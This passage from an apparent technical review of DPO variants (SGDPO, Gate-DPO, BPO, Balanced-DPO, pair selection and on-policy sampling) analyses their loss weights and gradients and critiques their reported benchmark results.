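Researchers usually try to keep DPO making progress by changing the loss, the preference pairs or the starting model rather than the optimiser. SGDPO is the only method below with the stated aim of escaping saddle points, but its formulas change the loss weight instead.

### SGDPO's pilot term

In SGDPO, each whole response competes with a random part of the other response. For every pair, the training code draws a subsequence of tokens from both responses. As before, x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses under the trained model, divided by their probabilities under the reference model. Let z₁ and z₂ be the same ratios for the two subsequences. The loss, which Zhu and colleagues call the pilot term, is then

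L = −½ ( log σ(β(log x₁ − log z₂)) + log σ(β(log z₁ − log x₂)) )

They hold z₁ and z₂ constant when they differentiate. In log-probabilities, the slopes become −βs₁/2 for the preferred response and βs₂/2 for the dispreferred one, where

s₁ = σ(−β(log x₁ − log z₂)) and s₂ = σ(−β(log z₁ − log x₂))

DPO applies one loss weight to both responses, whereas SGDPO gives each response its own. Suppose training has lowered the dispreferred response's log-probability by 40 nats, spread evenly over its tokens, and left the preferred response's unchanged. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.018. A subsequence with 60% of the dispreferred tokens has lost only 24 nats, so s₁, which SGDPO uses to weight the preferred response, is 0.083. The dispreferred response's s₂ is 0.018, the same as DPO's weight. SGDPO halves both, so the preferred response's final weight is 2.3 times DPO's and the dispreferred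 response's is half of DPO's.

The pilot term therefore makes the preferred response's weight fade more slowly. Zhu and colleagues prove that it always strengthens the preferred response's slope once the dispreferred response has become less likely, but their comparison leaves out the factor of ½. With it, both pushes start at half the strength of DPO's, although Adam largely cancels constant factors.

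By default, SGDPO's code draws different random sets of tokens for the trained model and the reference model. The ratios z₁ and z₂ then compare the probabilities of different tokens, so they vary randomly even at the first step, when the two models are identical. On Llama-3.1 Instruct, the default version scored 1.5% higher on MT-Bench than a version with matching tokens. Random variation in the loss weight may therefore explain part of SGDPO's gain.

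#### The benchmark results

Zhu and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B, running SFT on the base versions first. They trained each model for one epoch on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The fraction r sets the length of the subsequences relative to the shorter response in the pair.

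| Starting model | r | Before DPO | DPO | Best rival method | SGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 7.97 | 7.82 | 8.04 | 8.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B base | 0.9 | 7.03 | 6.85 | 7.26 | 7.44 |
| Qwen-2 7B Instruct | 0.9 | 7.78 | 8.21 | 8.27 | 8.36 |
| Qwen-2 7B base | 0.6 | 7.37 | 7.43 | 7.59 | 7.67 |

SGDPO came first in all four set-ups, but Zhu and colleagues tried five values of r for each model and kept the best. Picking the best of five on only 80 questions can by itself add a few hundredths of a point to the score. On Llama-3.1 base, SGDPO beat DPO at every value of r, by 3.1% to 8.6%. With Qwen-2 Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, however, SGDPO's length-controlled win rate was 23.89%, below DPO's 24.26% and IPO's 29.03%.

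Zhu and colleagues did not measure gradients or curvature, and their scores give another reason to doubt that SGDPO escaped saddle points. For both Llama models, the DPO-trained version scored lower than the starting model. If DPO had stalled near its starting point, the score should have stayed about the same, so the drop suggests that training moved the model in an unhelpful direction (or that the benchmark is noisy). Zhu and colleagues base their conclusion on Llama-3.1 Instruct, which they trained with r = 1.0. At that setting, the code removes tokens only from the longer response, so the pilot comparison is the same as DPO's when the two responses are equally long.

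The reward curves are no more informative. They plot β log x₁ and β log x₂ during training, and SGDPO's curves look more alike across the four models than DPO's do. A reward curve can level off because training has reached a minimum, because it is near a saddle point or because the loss weight has shrunk. In these runs the learning rate also followed a cosine schedule, which flattens any curve towards the end. The curves come from runs with r = 0.6, so for three of the four models they come from a different run than the benchmark score.

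### Gate-DPO and responses that are already unlikely

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, start from a side effect of the softmax function known as squeezing. When training keeps pushing down a response that is already very unlikely, probability moves towards the model's most likely output and away from nearly everything else, sometimes including the preferred response. Their method weakens the push on such responses with a gate between 0 and 1:

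gate = σ(α(q − τ))

Here q measures how likely the dispreferred response's tokens currently are. The sequence version uses their geometric mean, and the token version uses their 10th percentile. The threshold τ is the value of q at which the gate is half closed, and α, set to 50, controls how abruptly it closes. The sequence version sets τ to 0.1, so its gate is 0.99 when q is 0.2 and 0.08 when q is 0.05, and it never falls below 0.007. The token version sets τ to 0.005, so its gate never falls below 0.44.

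The code multiplies log x₂ by the gate inside the DPO loss and treats the gate as a constant when it computes the gradient:

∇L = −β · s_gate · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − gate · ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)), with s_gate = σ(−β(log x₁ − gate · log x₂))

The gate thus appears twice, once multiplying the push on the dispreferred response and once inside the loss weight. In the earlier example, where the dispreferred response has lost 40 nats, a gate of 0.08 reduces the margin to about 3 nats and raises the weight from DPO's 0.018 to 0.42. The preferred response therefore gets a push more than 20 times as strong as under DPO. The push on the dispreferred response is also stronger, about 0.03 against 0.018, because the higher weight more than offsets the gate.

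The gate also reduces the harm from gradient entanglement by shrinking the part of the update where the dispreferred response's gradient lowers the preferred response's probability.

#### Results on Pythia-410M

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. The table shows the change in log-probability, in nats, relative to the model before preference training. The last column is for responses unrelated to either one in the pair.

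| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence version | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token version | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

DPO produced the widest margin, so by its own loss it had not stalled, but it failed to make the preferred response more likely. IPO and Cal-DPO, which aim for a fixed margin or fixed rewards instead of widening the margin indefinitely, corrected most or all of this failure without a gate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far the probability of the dispreferred response falls, with or without a gate.

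This paper also tracks the loss weight, unlike most papers on DPO variants. Mouiche and Bahi averaged βs over held-out pairs during the first 4,500 training examples. The average fell by 43.5% under DPO and by 24.8% with the sequence gate. From a starting weight of 1/2, those declines leave average weights of about 0.28 and 0.38. The gate slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the average fell by only 5.0% under DPO but by 14.3% with the token gate.

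As the threshold τ rose from 0.001 to 0.15 in the sequence version, the decline in the weight shrank from 34.2% to 24.0%. This is good evidence that the gate slows the decline. It doesn't show that the slower decline rescued the preferred response, because every run with a higher weight also had a weaker relative push on the dispreferred one. An experiment could separate the two effects by applying the gate only inside the weight in one run and only to the dispreferred gradient in another.

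The evidence that users would notice a difference is weak. On 30 UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model and the loss.

### More supervised fine-tuning first

Feng and colleagues blamed poor SFT for bad starting points, which suggests a longer SFT phase. This can help if it leaves the reference model with fewer wrong rankings or reduces the overlap between the two responses' gradients. It can also hurt, because if SFT has already made a preferred response likely, its probability has less room to rise. However long SFT lasts, every pair starts with a weight of 1/2, because DPO measures progress from the model SFT produced.

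Mouiche and Bahi tested extended SFT followed by ordinary DPO. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 12.2 nats, slightly more than the 11.9 without extended SFT, and that of the dispreferred response fell by 23.3 nats instead of 26.4. When they added the token gate after the same extended SFT, the log-probability of the preferred response rose by 1.15 nats, so the improvement came from changing the loss rather than the starting model.

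The results were milder for the other three models. Extended SFT reduced the fall in the dispreferred response's log-probability from 30.5 to 22.6 nats on Qwen-0.5B and from 10.5 to 9.4 on Qwen1.5-7B, and it removed the small fall on LLaMA-7B. None of these runs tests whether training stalls when both responses are likely, because the comparison doesn't control how likely the responses were when DPO began.

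### Giving one response the whole push

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace DPO's margin with the smaller of two quantities, the preferred response's gain and a multiple α of the dispreferred response's loss:

L = −log σ(β · min(log x₁, −α log x₂))

At each step, only the quantity that is behind affects the gradient. Suppose the preferred response has lost 10 nats and the dispreferred one has lost 60. DPO's margin is 50 and its weight is 0.007. With α = 1, the balanced margin is −10 and the weight is 0.73, which applies entirely to the preferred response. DPO's weight is small whenever the gap between the two responses is wide, even if both have become less likely, whereas the balanced weight is small only if the preferred response has risen a long way and the dispreferred one has fallen a long way.

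Sun and colleagues show this shrinking of the low-gradient region on a map of the two rewards and predict that it will speed up convergence. They don't report gradient norms from training, so the prediction remains untested. Their training curves show that the preferred response's reward stays positive and keeps rising, while it declines under the ordinary margin.

The balanced margin works less well when both responses are likely. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.99 per token can gain at most 2.0 nats of log-probability, which caps the margin at 2.0 and keeps the loss no lower than about 0.60 when β = 0.1. The loss would hardly move, even though the preferred response might be close to probability 1.

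Training can also stall where the two quantities are equal, as they are at the start, if the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in the same direction. Any step that makes the preferred response more likely then also makes the dispreferred one more likely, so the smaller of the two quantities can't grow. DPO would still widen the margin in this case as long as the gradients differed in length.

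For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and paired correct answers with wrong ones. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with α = 0.3 for the balanced margin. The starting model scored 35.0%.

| Shape of the loss | Ordinary margin | Balanced margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 41.0% | 44.5% |
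| Hinge | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Squared, as in IPO | 43.1% | 43.9% |

The hinge loss keeps its full weight until the margin reaches a target, then drops to zero. Switching from the logistic to the hinge loss added only 0.7 points with the ordinary margin, while switching to the balanced margin added 3.5 or 5.0, depending on the loss. This suggests that the choice of which response to push matters more than how the weight fades. But most of the 5.7-point gain over DPO comes from one small benchmark, AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 30.0%, or seven more correct answers out of 30. DPO did better on MinervaMath, with 39.3% against 31.2%.

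### Balanced-DPO's reweighting

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame the ratio x₂/x₁ between DPO's two slopes, the same imbalance that Feng and colleagues described. When the loss is written in log-probabilities, that imbalance disappears. Their remedy, however, does change the update that the optimiser makes. Balanced-DPO multiplies log x₁ by λ and log x₂ by 1 − λ inside the loss, with

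λ = log π_θ(y_l | x) / (log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x))

If the preferred response has a log-probability of −50 and the dispreferred one −100, λ is 2/3 and the preferred response gets twice the multiplier of the dispreferred one. The multipliers also depend on length. If both responses have the same probability per token, the shorter one gets the larger multiplier, so the method favours the preferred response only when it is shorter.

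When the two responses are equally likely, λ is 1/2 and the loss is the same as DPO's with β halved. At a margin of 50, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss weight from 0.007 to 0.076. Any gain from Balanced-DPO could therefore come from the smaller effective β, and Ma and colleagues don't compare it with DPO at half the usual β.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The score labelled S.R., apparently the share of safe answers, rose from 68.2% under DPO to 86.2%. On Anthropic's HH dataset, it rose from 78.3% to 81.9%.

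Two simpler variants give a cleaner test because they leave the value of the loss unchanged and multiply only the preferred response's gradient. In the first, the multiplier lies between 1 and 1.3 and grows when the preferred response is the more likely of the two. This variant scored 77.7% on SafeRLHF, so modestly increasing the preferred response's gradient helped without any change to β. The second variant also shrinks that gradient when the preferred response is the less likely of the two. It scored 67.6%, slightly below DPO, and its validation loss sometimes jumped during training. The benefit seems to come from increasing the preferred response's gradient, and balancing the two gradients in both directions did not help.

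### Choosing which pairs to train on

The data can stall training before any weight fades. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and dispreferred responses are independent draws from two distributions, p_w and p_l:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x))^(1/β)

If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best policy is the reference model. Training then starts at the minimum of the loss, where the gradients from the pairs cancel, because the labels contain no information about which responses are better.

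This would seem to favour pairs with a large difference in quality. To test that, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before DPO.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
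| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

The quality of the preferred response mattered far more than the gap between the two responses. Even the most closely matched pairs at the top of the quality scale raised the win rate by 21 points, so a modest gap was enough for training to continue. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses fixed and changed only the dispreferred ones, the average gap in reward narrowed from 3.54 to 1.92 and the win rate fell by only 1.4 points. These experiments isolate the role of response quality well, but they don't measure whether close pairs produced weaker gradients.

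Another approach is to select pairs by how much the model still has to learn from them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that existing methods give conflicting advice. Some keep pairs with a large explicit margin, the gap between a reward model's two scores. Others keep pairs with a small implicit margin, which for DPO is the size of βΔ. Their own metric subtracts the second from the first:

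alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

A small implicit margin means the loss weight is still near 1/2, so the metric avoids pairs whose weight has fallen close to 0. But the absolute value also excludes pairs with a large negative margin, where the weight is close to 1 and the model most clearly disagrees with the label. Huang and colleagues exclude these pairs on purpose because the reward model may be wrong. In one of their examples, the reward model favoured an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. The metric gives this pair a score of 0.7, whereas a version without absolute values gives it 11.7.

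Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models trained on the top 40% of pairs by this metric did better than models trained on pairs chosen by either margin alone. The improvement could come from fewer wrong labels as easily as from stronger gradients. In DPO, if the reference model also scores the pairs, every implicit margin is zero, so the metric ranks pairs only by their explicit margin.

### Sampling pairs from the current model

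If pairs of likely responses stall training, sampling both responses from the current model should slow training down, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own answers.

Besides their bound for uniformly sampled pairs in the tabular model, Shi and colleagues constructed a three-response example in which uniform sampling shrinks the error in βΔ by at most a constant factor per step. Their mixed samplers shrink the error much faster.

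The reason lies in the shape of the logistic function σ. An error in a pair's margin produces a gradient roughly proportional to σ′(u), where u is the true reward gap, and σ flattens as the gap widens. Pairs with a wide gap therefore correct their errors more slowly. To compensate, a sampler should draw each pair in proportion to

1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u)

Uniform sampling supplies the constant 2, and a second sampler that favours pairs with a wide reward gap supplies the other two terms. With the right step size, one update then reduces the error to the order of its square. The true rewards are unknown in practice, so a practical version uses the model's own implicit rewards instead. The table gives the upper bounds on the error for rewards between 0 and 1.

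| Steps | Uniform sampling | Mixed, with true rewards | Mixed, with implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The theorem concerns slow convergence on a convex loss, which has no saddle points. It also covers only mild flattening. With reward gaps of at most 1, the ideal sampler draws the pairs with the largest gaps only 27% more often than those with the smallest. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers are guaranteed only steady progress down to a level set by the noise.

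In this framework, drawing both responses from the current model counts as uniform sampling, so it has no advantage in convergence rate, but it did have an advantage in practice. Shi and colleagues trained language models for three rounds on two sets of prompts, using a reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts, averaged over three seeds.

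| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Current model | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

After three rounds, sampling from the current model outperformed sampling from the reference model by 5.0 and 4.5 points. This result and those of Yan and colleagues indicate that pairs of responses the model is likely to produce speed up learning. Shi and colleagues suggest that an error in the margin lowers reward more when it concerns responses that the current or the ideal policy often produces. The one-step formula from Jian and colleagues is consistent with this, because an update on a likely response does more to change what the model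 writes.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of likelihood, though, because pairs from the current model are also newer than pairs from the reference model and show the mistakes the model makes now. Responses from one model can also be very similar, which weakens a pair's gradient even when both responses are likely.

Drawing only the dispreferred response from the current model makes the early gradient roughly the SFT gradient on the preferred responses, plus a term that keeps the model near the reference. The average of ∇log π_θ(y | x) over responses sampled from the model is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. While the loss weights are still close to 1/2, the dispreferred responses' contributions to the gradient therefore nearly cancel.

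Pan and colleagues derived this approximation for small β and then tested it on UltraFeedback. DPO with fixed preferred responses and freshly sampled dispreferred ones reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same preferred responses. This form of DPO should slow down as the preferred responses become likely, just as SFT does.

Small amounts of such data can still help ordinary DPO. When Pan and colleagues added a 10% share of pairs whose dispreferred responses came from the current model, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. A 20% share gave 39.2%. With low-quality preferred responses, the 10% share raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.
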